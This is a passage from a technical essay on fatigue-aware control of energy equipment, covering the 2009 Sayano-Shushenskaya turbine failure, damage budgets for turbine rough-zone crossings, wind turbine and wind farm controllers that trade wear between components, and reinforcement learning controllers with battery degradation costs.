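In a Francis turbine, a common type in large plants, water enters from the side through adjustable vanes called wicket gates. It turns a wheel with fixed blades, called the runner, and leaves downwards through a widening pipe called the draft tube. Because the blades are fixed, they suit one flow best. Near that flow, the water leaves the runner with little rotation. When the gates are partly closed, the water leaves still spinning and can form a thick vortex below the runner.

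Федоров and Петреня (2021), in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*, explain that this vortex can become unstable and circle the centre of the draft tube. This sends pressure pulses through the water and the machine, and resonance in the water passage can make them larger. Engineers call the power range where this happens the rough zone. Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), which summarises a talk by the turbine specialist Don Erpenbeck, puts it at about 40% to 60% of full power. Erpenbeck compares passing through it to an earthquake and says operators try to cross it quickly and not too often.

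At Sayano-Shushenskaya, the plant where the accident happened, the rough zone took up almost half of each turbine's range. Water Power Magazine gives the zones for unit 2 from the official report:

| Zone | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–265 MW | Acceptable |
| II | 265–570 MW | Rough, not recommended |
| III | 570–640 MW | Acceptable |
| IV | Above 640 MW | Prohibited |

The boundaries shift with the water level behind the dam. Engineers established them in full-scale tests in the late 1980s, according to *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021).

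Each pressure pulse loads and unloads the metal, so under Miner's rule it uses up a small share of the metal's fatigue life. At one pulse per second, an hour in the zone adds 3,600 cycles. The plant's load controller could reportedly change output by 30 MW per second, which would take a turbine across the 305 MW zone in about ten seconds and add only about ten cycles.

A crossing still does damage because it also moves the steady water load on the machine from one level to another, which adds a single larger stress cycle. The fatigue life of steel parts commonly falls with at least the cube of the stress range, so a cycle with five times the stress range does at least 125 times the damage. A limit therefore has to cover both the number of crossings and the time in the zone.

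### The night before the accident

The Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant, on the Yenisei River in Siberia, had ten 640 MW turbines. Each turbine had a head cover, a steel lid above the runner that kept pressurised water out of the powerhouse. Eighty studs, each 8 cm thick, fastened the cover's rim.

The Sayano-Shushenskaya plant mainly supplied steady power. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings, states that the Bratsk plant normally handled 80% of the region's load regulation and Sayano-Shushenskaya the other 20%. Aluminium smelters made up most of the demand, and their load could change abruptly. Staff had previously set each turbine's load by hand, but to improve frequency control, the owner introduced automatic joint load control, which divided the required power among the turbines. The new system entered commercial operation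 in the first half of 2009, and engineers connected unit 2 to it in June.

Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* reconstructs the night from plant logs. At 8:31 p.m. on 16 August, a fire alarm went off at Bratsk, and the fire cut the plant's communication lines to the regional control centre. The dispatcher told Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over regulation. At 11:14 p.m., dispatchers decided to start unit 2 and have it respond first to load changes.

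They considered unit 2 the most reliable because it had recently been repaired. Between January and March, crews had welded cavitation damage on its runner and installed a new governor, the device that moves the gates. But the crews did not rebalance the runner after welding, and the unit kept vibrating. The plant had taken it out of service again in early August because of the vibration and was holding it in reserve.

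According to Erpenbeck, unit 2 ran at about 600 MW at midnight and then between 50 and 250 MW for most of the night. Its load changed 12 times between midnight and 2:30 a.m. The plant's total output ranged from 2,800 to 4,415 MW over the night. In the morning, unit 2 climbed to about 600 MW, dropped back and climbed again. It was at 605 MW at 8:00 a.m. and 475 MW, well inside the rough zone, at 8:13.

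Twenty-five seconds later, the recorded load fell to zero. The head cover tore loose, and water threw the turbine and the generator's rotor, about 1,700 tonnes in all, out of their pit. The flood killed 75 people and injured 13.

### Four crossings or six

Федоров and Петреня, who both served on official commissions after the accident, write that unit 2 crossed zone II five times after its 11:14 p.m. start and failed during the sixth crossing. Water Power Magazine also reports about six crossings. Erpenbeck counts four within an hour, two up and two down.

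The counts probably cover different periods. The climb from rest to 600 MW is one crossing, and the drop after midnight is a second. The morning's two climbs and two descents bring the total to six, and the failure occurred during the last descent. Erpenbeck's count of four would then cover only the morning.

The count also depends on where the rough zone's boundaries are set. Erpenbeck puts this turbine's rough zone at about 300 to 450 MW, much narrower than the official one. By his boundaries, unit 2 had not yet re-entered the zone when it was at 475 MW. An automatic counter would need fixed boundaries for each water level, and a rule for a turbine that enters the zone and turns back.

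Федоров and Петреня count 210 crossings under the joint controller, including six on the night of the accident. If every crossing did equal damage, those six would account for about 3% of the damage from crossings.

### What investigators found on the studs

Erpenbeck reports that 41 of the 80 studs had fatigue fractures and that six had undamaged threads, from which he infers that those six had no nuts. JEPIC gives the six as a share of 49 studs. If both figures come from the same examination, 41 of the 49 studs examined had fatigue fractures, which is about 84% rather than 51%.

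On average, fatigue cracks covered about 65% of the cross-section of the examined studs, which suggests gradual growth rather than a single overload. Федоров and Петреня expect that the cracks grew to some degree in step with the rise in vibration. They also suggest that the six nuts may have unscrewed themselves, whereas Power Magazine concludes that nobody had fitted them.

In either case, the other 74 studs each carried about 8% more load, and by the cube law they would fatigue about 26% faster. A loose joint also exposes studs to more of the varying load than a tight one does. The same crossing could therefore do more damage in August than in March, which is another example of path dependence.

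### What broke the weakened studs

Even the cracked studs may have been strong enough for normal operation. Frank Hamill, a hydropower engineer, estimates in Water Power Magazine that 80 sound studs could resist about 23,000 tonnes. If six carried nothing and the rest had lost 65% of their cross-section, they could still resist roughly 7,400 tonnes. Hamill estimates that still water would push up on the outer part of the cover with a force of about 2,000 tonnes, while the machine's weight of 1,500 tonnes would press down against it. The real strength was probably below 7,400 tonnes, because cracked studs do not share a load evenly, but the margin explains why engineers have looked for a separate trigger.

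Hamill proposes that unit 2 suddenly lost its electrical load and its gates closed too fast. Water already in the draft tube would have kept moving away from the runner and left a pocket of vapour. When the pocket collapsed, the returning water would have struck the underside of the cover at about 8.5 metres per second. The pressure rise, expressed as a height of water, is

ΔH = (a / g) × ΔV = (900 / 9.81) × 8.5 ≈ 780 metres,

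where a is the speed of a pressure wave in metres per second, g is the acceleration of gravity and ΔV is the change in water speed. Over 49 square metres of cover, that gives about 38,000 tonnes for a tenth of a second, enough to break even new studs. Hamill calls the figure an upper limit and his analysis speculative.

The photographs give him some support. The rim of the cover looked undistorted, as if all the studs had failed together, and the gates had broken outwards. Two other turbines, units 7 and 9, were also wrecked, which fatigue in unit 2 alone does not explain. But his calculation requires the gates to close in less than about six seconds, and Erpenbeck says 10 to 15 seconds is typical. Hamill (2020), in *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*, had found no record of the actual closing time.

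The official account attributes the failure to fatigue from vibration. Eight days after the accident, Nikolai Kutin, head of the safety regulator Rostekhnadzor, rejected hydraulic impact as the cause and blamed an overload of unit 2, according to Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009). The regulator published a report that October naming "multiple additional variable loads" as the main cause, but the report did not establish where those loads came from. The regulator withdrew it a few months later.

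Records from a nearby seismic station support a more gradual failure. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* reports that they contained no sign of a hydraulic impact, only small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose. Researchers matched the first of these vibrations to the first nuts breaking off. In a 2015 presentation, representatives of the plant's owner, RusHydro, also concluded that no shock had caused the accident. Their conclusion is weaker as independent confirmation because Victor Seleznev, who co-wrote the presentation, had also published research on the plant's vibrations that Science First Hand cites.

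Other proposed causes include a short circuit and contact between the generator's moving and stationary parts. Kuznetsov and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that interaction between the turbine, generator and governor could produce oscillations. In *Необратимые перемещения плотины Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС как возможная причина аварии в августе 2009*, Тетельмин links the seasonal worsening of vibration to movement of the dam and the temperature of the pipes that feed the turbines.

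In most of these accounts, fatigue still matters, because sound studs would have had far more reserve strength. The exception is Hamill's upper estimate, under which unit 2 might have failed even with new studs. In that case, the missing protection was a limit on how fast the gates could close, and counting crossings would not have prevented the accident.

### A vibration limit that nobody enforced

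The joint controller sent unit 2 into zone II to supply the power the grid needed. Operating there was inadvisable but not prohibited, and plant staff did not object. The accident resembles the battery and transformer cases in that the controller followed permitted power commands without counting the fatigue they caused.

But unit 2 was also far outside another limit, as its turbine bearing vibrated with an amplitude of 840 micrometres against a maximum of 160. According to Power Magazine, the amplitude had quadrupled since 21 April, which implies that it was already over the limit then, at about 210 micrometres. The next highest reading in the plant just before the accident was 200 micrometres.

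Staff had the information they needed to stop the machine. Unit 2 had a working vibration monitor, but the plant had not formally accepted it for continuous use, so operators were not allowed to rely on its data. Erpenbeck says operators switched off alarms that kept sounding. The Investigative Committee of Russia states that the chief engineer knew the vibration was above the limit and that two monitoring employees deliberately rated it too favorably. A court convicted seven managers and employees in December 2014. The director and chief engineer each received six years in prison.

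The failure was therefore partly one of enforcement. An automatic shutdown at 160 micrometres would have taken unit 2 out of service long before the Bratsk fire, without any calculation of accumulated damage. The accident is better evidence of what happens when a controller has no access to one of a machine's instantaneous limits than of what happens when the machine stays within all of them.

During reconstruction, engineers connected vibration monitoring to the plant's protection system through three redundant channels, which Федоров and Петреня describe as a first in world hydropower. The new turbines also vibrate several times less and have a narrower rough zone. These changes address excessive vibration, but a turbine can still accumulate fatigue over thousands of crossings of the rough zone even when its vibration is acceptable.

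### A limit the load controller could have enforced

The simplest rule would bar the controller from holding a turbine's output in zone II. This would reduce the hours spent there but could increase the number of crossings. If the grid needed an average of 475 MW from one turbine, the controller might alternate between 265 and 570 MW.

A lifetime limit would count both kinds of use:

a × N + b × T ≤ B.

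N is the number of crossings since the last stud inspection, T is the number of hours in the zone, a is the damage from one crossing, b is the damage from one hour in the zone, and B is the damage allowed before the next inspection. Engineers could estimate a and b by measuring strain in the studs during test crossings. The controller already had the power readings needed to calculate N and T. Regulators require comparable counts for some reactor and aircraft parts.

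Fixed values of a and b would suit a healthy turbine but underestimate damage in one that vibrates badly. If stress in the studs rises in proportion to bearing vibration, then under the cube law an hour at 840 micrometres does about as much damage as six days at 160. Bearing vibration is only a rough guide to stud stress, so engineers would have to test the assumption of proportionality before using it in a limit.

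A crossing limit also has to leave the plant able to follow the grid. Nine turbines were running that night. If they all had the same zones as unit 2, they could have produced these totals with no turbine in zone II:

| Turbines at 570–640 MW | Turbines at 0–265 MW | Possible plant output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2,280–3,885 MW |
| 5 | 4 | 2,850–4,260 MW |
| 6 | 3 | 3,420–4,635 MW |

With five turbines in the upper range and four in the lower one, the plant could have followed any load from 2,850 to 4,260 MW without any turbine crossing between ranges. The night's full range was 2,800 to 4,415 MW, and two turbines would have had to cross each time the load moved from one end to the other. If the plant had left unit 2 switched off, three of the other eight would have had to cross. The controller could have rotated the crossings among the turbines so that no single one took most of the wear.

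This arrangement has drawbacks. Turbines in the lower range waste water, and Erpenbeck considers running them there for long periods destructive too, because small vortices form between the blades. Whenever one turbine jumps by 305 MW, the others have to compensate. The controller would therefore need to compare the damage in several operating states. A dispatcher would also need authority to exceed the crossing limit in an emergency, and the extra damage would still be added to the count.

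### A learned controller for pumped storage

Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a controller that includes a measure of wear. Their plant stores energy by pumping water uphill. A conventional pump turns at a speed set by the grid's frequency, but power electronics let the pump in their plant vary its speed. The most efficient speed depends on how much power the plant must draw, so a fixed-speed pump runs inefficiently at most loads.

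The design has two layers. A conventional controller adjusts the guide vanes so that average power over each five-minute block matches the amount the plant has promised. A reinforcement learning program adjusts only the pump's speed, by at most 4 hertz from its rated 50. The program receives a penalty based on an operation-degradation index, calculated every second:

index = 1.00 × |ΔP| / P_ref + 0.05 × |ΔG| / r_G + 0.70 × ℓ.

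ΔP is the change in power since the previous second, P_ref is the rated power of 80 MW, ΔG is the change in vane opening, r_G is the fastest permitted change, and ℓ is the shortfall from peak efficiency. The terms stand for stress on the motor windings, wear on the vane mechanism, and cavitation and erosion of the runner.

Kwon and colleagues say that delivery over each block is guaranteed because the vanes can always compensate for the permitted changes in speed. In their model, a 4-hertz change alters the flow by 8%, which the vanes can offset in roughly 10 to 15 seconds at typical loads. The fixed range prevents the learned program from commanding an extreme speed, but the delivered power is still not exact, as the block errors below show.

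The comparison covers a fixed-speed controller, an optimiser with a full model of the plant and a 45-second forecast, and a learned controller whose training ignored wear. Each simulation lasts one hour, with either moderate changes in demand or frequent changes of up to 15 MW.

| Controller | Average block error, moderate / frequent changes | Average index, moderate / frequent changes |
|---|---|---|
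| Fixed speed | 0.191 / 1.164 MW | 0.0134 / 0.0156 |
| Optimiser | 0.616 / 1.295 MW | 0.0060 / 0.0120 |
| Learned, without wear | 0.218 / 0.290 MW | 0.0157 / 0.0188 |
| Learned, with wear | 0.300 / 1.179 MW | 0.0036 / 0.0068 |

Including wear in the controller's training reduced the index by 73% and 56% compared with fixed speed. Training on delivery alone raised the index above the fixed-speed level in both cases. When demand changed often, however, the wear-aware controller missed its power commitments by four times as much as the controller trained on delivery alone.

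Nearly all of the reduction comes from better efficiency. With moderate changes, the efficiency term fell from 0.0102 to 0.0001, while the two movement terms together rose slightly, from 0.0032 to 0.0035. With frequent changes, the movement terms stayed at 0.0064. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the weight given to efficiency, and the study includes no test of whether an efficiency shortfall of about 1.5% causes that much wear in a real pump.

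The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate test that varied the strength of the efficiency penalties, the advantage over fixed speed was only about 20% with moderate changes, including at the original setting, and 40% to 49% with frequent changes. Kwon and colleagues do not explain the gap between 20% and 73%.

The program receives a moving average that gives each new second a weight of 2%, so after five minutes a past reading retains less than 0.3% of its original weight. The index therefore can't serve as a damage budget either. After a few quiet minutes, the average would be the same for a pump that had run hard for ten years as for a new one. Enforcing a lifetime limit would require a running total that carries over between blocks, and a rule for what the controller must give up as the total approaches the limit.

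The simulation covers only pumping, so it does not test how a learned controller would handle the rough zone of a generating turbine. Kwon and colleagues plan to extend it to generation, where variable speed could give a controller another way to avoid damaging conditions.

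## Wind turbine control that moves fatigue between components

A wind turbine bends with every gust and every turn of its rotor, so fatigue largely determines how long its main parts last. A controller can reduce some of this bending by changing the blades' pitch, the generator's torque or the direction the rotor faces, but each adjustment also puts load on some part of the turbine. If the controller's objective includes fatigue in only one part, it may protect that part by wearing out another.

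Most of the evidence in this section comes from simulations, with some from wind-tunnel tests and a field experiment that compared power output. The single-turbine controllers are conventional automation, although one uses a neural network for its predictions. Several of the controllers for whole wind farms are learning controllers.

### How a turbine is loaded

The wind pushes each blade backwards and bends it at the root, which engineers call flapwise bending. Wind is usually faster higher up, so this load rises and falls once per turn. The blade's own weight also bends it once per turn, in the plane of the rotor. A 5 MW reference turbine that researchers often simulate turns about 12 times a minute at its rated speed, which would be more than 6 million turns a year.

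The combined push on the three blades, called thrust, bends the tower. The wind also twists the drivetrain, which connects the rotor to the generator.

A controller can pitch the blades (rotate them about their long axis) to change how much force they take from the wind. It can also change the generator's torque or yaw the rotor to face a new direction. *LIDAR-Assisted Exact Output Regulation for Load Mitigation in Wind Turbines* (2019) reports that changes in torque twist the drive shaft and add to its fatigue. Pitch movements wear the bearings at the blade roots, and fast ones also change the thrust, which fatigues the tower and possibly the blades.

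### The damage-equivalent load

Engineers compare irregular load histories by converting each one into a damage-equivalent load (DEL), the size of a load cycle that, repeated a fixed number of times, would do the same damage as the real history.

The calculation starts with a list of cycles from rainflow counting. Suppose a part survives N = K / S^m cycles of size S, where K and m are constants of the material. By Miner's rule, the damage from the whole history is the sum of nᵢ × Sᵢ^m / K, where nᵢ is the number of cycles of size Sᵢ. Setting this equal to the damage from n_eq cycles of one size gives

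DEL = (Σ nᵢ × Sᵢ^m / n_eq)^(1/m).

The exponent m is commonly 3 to 5 for steel and about 10 for glass-fibre blades. The table shows its effect on a history of 1,000 cycles of size 1 and one cycle of size 5, with n_eq set to 1,000. One unit of damage is the damage from one cycle of size 1.

| Exponent m | Damage from the 1,000 small cycles | Damage from the large cycle | Large cycle's share | DEL |
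|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 11% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,125 | 76% | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9,765,625 | 99.99% | 2.51 |

A thousand small load cycles cause little fatigue in a blade but matter in the steel parts, so the same hour of wind can fatigue a blade through one gust and a tower through constant swaying.

The exponent also makes percentage changes in DEL hard to compare. A 10% rise in DEL means 33% more damage with an exponent of 3, 61% more with 5 and 159% more with 10. If a controller lowers a blade's DEL by 5% and raises the tower's by 5%, blade damage falls by about 40% (exponent 10) and tower damage rises by about 28% (exponent 5). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much life each part has left.

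The formula ignores the average stress. *Lidar-assisted model predictive control of wind turbine fatigue via online rainflow counting* (Loew and Bottasso, 2022) explains that a cycle does more damage when the average stress is positive, and corrects for this before counting damage.

### Turning each blade separately

Conventional controllers pitch all three blades to the same angle. Individual pitch control varies each blade's angle during the turn to cancel the once-per-turn load. *Analysis and optimal individual pitch control decoupling* (2018) describes the usual method, which starts from measurements of how far each blade bends out of the rotor's plane. The controller converts them into two slowly changing quantities:

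M_tilt = (2/3) × Σ Mᵢ × cos ψᵢ

M_yaw = (2/3) × Σ Mᵢ × sin ψᵢ

Mᵢ is the bending moment on blade i, and ψᵢ is the blade's angle from the top of the turn. If the wind is steadily stronger at the top, each blade goes through a cycle, but M_tilt stays constant and is much easier to control. The controller calculates corrections that bring both quantities towards zero, then converts them back into an angle for each blade:

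βᵢ = β₀ + β_tilt × cos ψᵢ + β_yaw × sin ψᵢ.

Here β₀ is the angle that all the blades share. The pitch drives take time to respond, so engineers add an offset to ψᵢ in the second conversion. In field tests on CART3, a three-bladed research turbine, the once-per-turn and twice-per-turn loads needed different offsets, which the testers found by experiment.

To get this benefit, the blade has to move almost constantly. If the correction swings a blade by 2° either way, the blade moves through 8° in each rotor revolution. On the 5 MW reference turbine at rated speed, that is about 5,800° an hour. The blade never moves faster than about 2.5° per second, so limits on angle and speed would probably not stop it. The bearing rolls back and forth over the same 4° arc, which concentrates the wear.

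Engineers measure this use as pitch travel, the total angle moved in either direction, or as actuator duty cycle, the average pitch speed as a share of the maximum. In the example, a drive with a top speed of 8° per second would have a duty cycle of about 20%. Neither measure is enough to calculate bearing damage, which also depends on the load on the bearing as it moves.

*Fault-Tolerant Individual Pitch Control of Floating Offshore Wind Turbines* (2020) simulates a controller that restricts its corrections to the once-per-turn and twice-per-turn frequencies. The controller pitched the blades much more slowly than a conventional individual pitch controller, and the duty cycle fell by up to 38%. With a fault on the third blade, the conventional method reduced the variation in bending by 42% on the first blade but only 9% on the second, which left the rotor more unbalanced. Averaging the reduction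 across the blades would hide this difference.

Controllers can sometimes reduce loads without more pitching. *LIDAR-Assisted Exact Output Regulation* describes a controller that measures the approaching wind with lidar, a laser instrument. In one-hour simulations of strong, turbulent wind, this controller used much less pitch travel than the baseline controller.

An owner could also run individual pitch control only in rough wind. Suppose a turbine spends a tenth of its hours in wind that makes the blade's DEL 50% higher than usual. With an exponent of 10, those hours cause about 87% of the blade's damage. If individual pitch control lowers the DEL by 10%, running it all the time prevents about 65% of the damage. Running it only in rough wind still prevents about 56%, with about a tenth of the extra pitch travel.

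### Turning a rotor out of the wind

Each turbine leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. Most wind farms use greedy control, in which each turbine faces the wind and maximises its own output. Wake steering turns an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind so that its wake passes to one side of the turbines behind it.

For example, three turbines in a row might produce 1, 0.6 and 0.6 units of power. Turning the first by 20° might cut its output to 0.88. If the other two then produce 0.7 each, the farm produces 2.28 units instead of 2.2, a gain of about 4%.

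The effect on fatigue is less predictable. A rotor turned away from the wind meets it at an angle, so the force on each blade varies during each rotation. This variation can add to or partly cancel the variation that uneven wind already causes, depending on which way the rotor is turned. Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, cite earlier work showing that reversing the yaw offset can turn a reduction in blade load into an increase.

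A wake should reduce the loads on a downstream turbine if it misses the turbine entirely, but it can increase them if it covers half the rotor, because each blade then passes in and out of the slower air once per turn. Moving a wake from the middle of a rotor to its edge might therefore raise both the turbine's output and its fatigue.

The evidence on energy is stronger than the evidence on wear. *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model* (2022) reports higher energy production from a commercial-scale farm. In one of its experiments, the operators turned a turbine by up to 25° in either direction when the wind was between about 4 and 12 metres per second. The analysis compared one-minute averages of the turbines' power in low-turbulence winds of 6 to 8 metres per second. These averages are suitable for comparing power, but they cannot show individual load cycles because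 a large rotor turns roughly ten times a minute. Turning the turbine only in moderate winds probably limits the harm to glass-fibre blades, since their most damaging cycles tend to occur in rougher conditions.

*Yaw misalignment in powertrain degradation modeling for wind farm control* analyzes the drivetrain separately and proposes calculating its damage in advance for many combinations of wind speed, turbulence, power demand and yaw. A farm controller could then look up how turning a turbine would affect drivetrain damage, and the same method could cover other parts.

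### Counting cycles inside a predictive controller

A predictive controller simulates the next few seconds, chooses the pitch and torque that give the best result, applies them briefly and repeats the calculation. Fatigue is difficult to include because the usual optimisation methods need a smooth function, and the result of rainflow counting does not vary smoothly with stress. A small change in stress can alter which turning points form a cycle.

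Instead of penalising fatigue damage directly, many designers penalised the speed at which the top of the tower moves. This speed is easy to compute, but it has no price, so it is hard to weigh against revenue. In *Direct online rainflow-counting and indirect fatigue penalization methods for model predictive control*, Loew, Obradovic and Bottasso (2019) instead ran a standard rainflow count and periodically replaced it with linear functions based on its output. In simulation, this method earned a higher profit than two simpler penalties at every wind speed they tested.

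Loew and Bottasso developed a later version that updates every tenth of a second:

1. The controller simulates tower stress over a period of up to eight seconds.
2. It joins this forecast to a stored list of past turning points and runs a rainflow count on the combined history.
3. It fixes which turning points belong together, then adjusts pitch and torque to make the resulting cycles less costly.

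The stored list, called the residue, contains turning points that have not yet formed a full cycle. Once two of them complete a cycle, the controller can delete both, because no future stress will pair with them. The list stayed well below 100 entries in practical tests, so the controller can track slow cycles without storing the whole history.

In a simulated gust, this memory changed how the controller responded. The tower had been steady beforehand, so the controller counted the gust as a small cycle. When Loew and Bottasso instead started the residue at zero stress, as though the tower had just been upright, the controller counted a much larger half cycle and limited the tower's movement more.

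The method makes several approximations. While the controller optimises, the turning points can move up or down in stress, but their timing and pairing stay fixed. The main version also uses an exponent of 2, although the tower material's exponent is 5 at low stress, so doubling the size of a stress cycle multiplies the calculated damage by 4 instead of 32. Loew and Bottasso tried an exponent of 5 together with the residue, but the results were unsatisfactory. They used a realistic damage curve to evaluate the finished controllers.

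Loew and Bottasso simulated the 5 MW reference turbine in turbulent wind and defined profit as revenue minus the cost of tower fatigue. The best version of their controller made 30% more profit than a conventional controller. They do not consider this a key finding, because the conventional controller was not designed to maximise profit or reduce fatigue. The gain was 2.5% over the best predictive controller with the simpler tower penalty, and about 5% when the lidar gave a poorer forecast. With a perfect forecast and the longest prediction period, the simpler controller made 0.4% more profit.

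Pitch travel was about six times the conventional controller's under the simpler penalty, and slightly higher under rainflow counting. The optimisation included a small penalty on fast pitching, but the profit figure did not deduct the cost of wear on the pitch system or of fatigue in the blades and drivetrain. The controller's internal model had no variable for blade bending, so it could not have calculated blade fatigue. Some of the 30% gain may therefore come from shifting wear to parts the calculation left out. Loew and Bottasso list these omissions and warn against using the figures for business decisions.

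Part of the extra movement seems to come from errors in the internal model. In *Adaptive economic wind turbine control*, Anand and Bottasso (2026) add a neural network that corrects the model's predictions. They train it beforehand so engineers can check it before use. In simulation, the corrected controller earned more profit with significantly less pitch and torque travel than the uncorrected one. Its fatigue cost covers the tower's front-to-back and side-to-side movement, but still not the blades or drivetrain. Anand and Bottasso also leave out the effect of fatigue on reliability and maintenance costs, because they lack data and models that link loads to failure rates.

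### Learned control of a whole farm

Reinforcement learning suits wake steering because the best angles depend on complicated airflow. But a program that learned on a real farm would perform badly at first, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) warns that this could reduce output for years. If the program trains in a simulator instead, any load estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of loads.

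Some recent work concentrates on power output. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) tests learned farm control in a wind tunnel with changing wind directions and discusses it as a way to raise power. In *Noise Steering* (2026), a program chooses the power and yaw angle of simulated turbines to maximise the farm's power within a noise limit. In the more detailed simulator, it can change each yaw setting by up to 5° every three seconds, but its objective has no term for fatigue or wear on the yaw mechanism.

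Other work includes loads. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of test problems for learned farm control, penalises them. Åstrand and colleagues go further and set a limit. They simulate three turbines, each with its own learning program, and reward the programs for the farm's total power. A neural network estimates the DEL for flapwise bending at each blade root, averaged over the last ten minutes. The programs receive a penalty if

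max(DEL, learned control) / max(DEL, greedy control) > 1 + Δ,

where each maximum is over the three turbines and Δ is 10%, 20% or 30%.

Without a limit, the front turbine's blade load fell, while the load on the turbine behind it generally rose. In a test with turbulence not used in training, the downstream load rose less with the 20% and 30% limits than it did without a limit. The programs trained with the 10% limit exceeded it and produced more power than those with the 20% limit. This comparison used one set of trained programs per limit and a single sample of turbulence, so it does not show how often violations would occur.

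The formula also allows fatigue load to shift from one turbine to another. If greedy control gives blade DELs of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.3, a 10% limit allows any turbine to reach 1.54, which is 10% above the highest of the three. The front turbine's load could therefore rise by 54%, from 1.0 to 1.54, without a penalty. With an exponent of 10, that would multiply its blade damage by about 75. This did not happen in the simulation, but the limit would not have prevented it.

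This is not a lifetime limit either. If the most loaded turbine's damage-equivalent load stayed 10% above the greedy level for years, its blades would use up their life about 2.6 times as fast. The programs receive wind and yaw readings but no load readings, so they cannot respond to accumulated damage once training ends. Åstrand and colleagues also note that ten-minute averaging may hide the effect of yaw oscillations.

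### Limits for the parts outside the calculation

The fatigue terms in these controllers cover only a small part of the machine:

| Controller | Fatigue counted in the objective | Fatigue not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Loew and Bottasso | Tower base | Blades, drivetrain, pitch bearings |
| Anand and Bottasso | Tower base, in two directions | Blades, drivetrain, pitch bearings |
| Åstrand and colleagues | Flapwise bending at the blade root | Other blade loads, tower, drivetrain, yaw mechanism |
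| *Noise Steering* | None | All parts |

Adding more parts to the objective helps, but a controller that minimizes their combined fatigue can still move fatigue from one part to another. Suppose the blades use 5% of their life a year and the pitch bearings 4%. A new controller changes these to 2% and 6%. The sum falls from 9% to 8%, but the bearings now last less than 17 years instead of 25. If the turbine is due to retire after 20 years, the blades' extra life has little value and the owner has to replace the bearings.

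A specification can prevent this by giving every part its own damage budget:

D_k ≤ B_k for every part k.

The controller may still move damage between parts, but only to parts with life to spare. The same principle works across a farm. *Economic lifetime-aware wind farm control* (2025) feeds each turbine's current damage into the optimisation and sets target lifetimes for selected turbines, so a worn turbine can have a stricter limit than a new one. *First experimental results on lifetime-aware wind farm control* (2024) tested lifetime-aware wake steering on three model turbines in a wind tunnel and found that it could improve the farm's economic performance. The test relied on damage estimators, and a real farm would need them for every part with a damage budget.

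For a part with no reliable damage estimate, the owner can limit the movements that wear it, such as pitch travel, yaw travel and changes in torque, which are easy to count from the controller's commands. The limits would be crude, since a degree of travel does more harm under a heavy load than under a light one, but they would expose a large transfer of wear. Loew and Bottasso cite an earlier predictive controller that only doubled pitch travel. A cap at double would have ruled out the settings behind Loew and Bottasso's 30% gain, and the designers would have had to find out how much profit remained without the extra pitching.

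## Learning controllers tested on equipment that wears

A designer can include wear in the reward used to train a learning controller or in the state, the readings from which the controller chooses each action. The learned wind farm programs trained with a penalty on blade fatigue but received no load readings once training ended.

Researchers have tested both approaches on batteries, an invented industrial process, robot tools and simulated machines of unknown durability. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, although one group also ran its controllers on a real robot arm until the tools broke.

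### Why rainflow damage does not fit the usual reward

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Under that assumption, a program can learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in state s. After each step, it corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

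Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. η sets the size of the correction, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The method works best if a useful reward arrives at every step and depends only on the state and action. If the state contains only the battery's charge, rainflow damage also depends on the history before that state. As the first section showed, the same discharge from 50% to 40% can do nine times as much damage after one history as after another.

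Suppose a designer penalizes a whole cycle only when it closes. A controller that acts every ten seconds takes 720 steps in a two-hour cycle, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty has less than a thousandth of its full weight at the first step. Srinivasa and colleagues describe learning from such rare, late penalties as inefficient and unstable.

A flat wear cost per unit of energy could be applied at every step, but it leads to poor decisions. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* shows this with a conventional optimiser and a simulated 1 MW, 0.25 MWh battery. The cells cost $300 per kilowatt-hour and last 3,000 cycles at 80% depth, so the flat cost is 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour discharged. When the penalty for ignoring the grid's signal was higher than this, the optimiser followed the signal completely, however deep the cycles.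 When the penalty was lower, the battery stayed idle and earned nothing. With a rainflow-based cost, the battery followed the signal within a limited range of charge in both cases.

### A controller that remembers turning points

Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, add the missing history to the state. Their controller receives the electricity price, the grid's regulation signal, the battery's present charge, and its charge at the last three turning points. The rainflow test needs those four charge values.

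The cost of each step is the increase in damage since the step before:

cost = α × exp(β × |c + b − c₂|) − α × exp(β × |c − c₂|).

c is the charge, b is the change during the step, c₂ is the charge at the latest turning point still in memory, and α and β depend on the battery. The controller therefore pays for a deep cycle gradually, as the cycle deepens.

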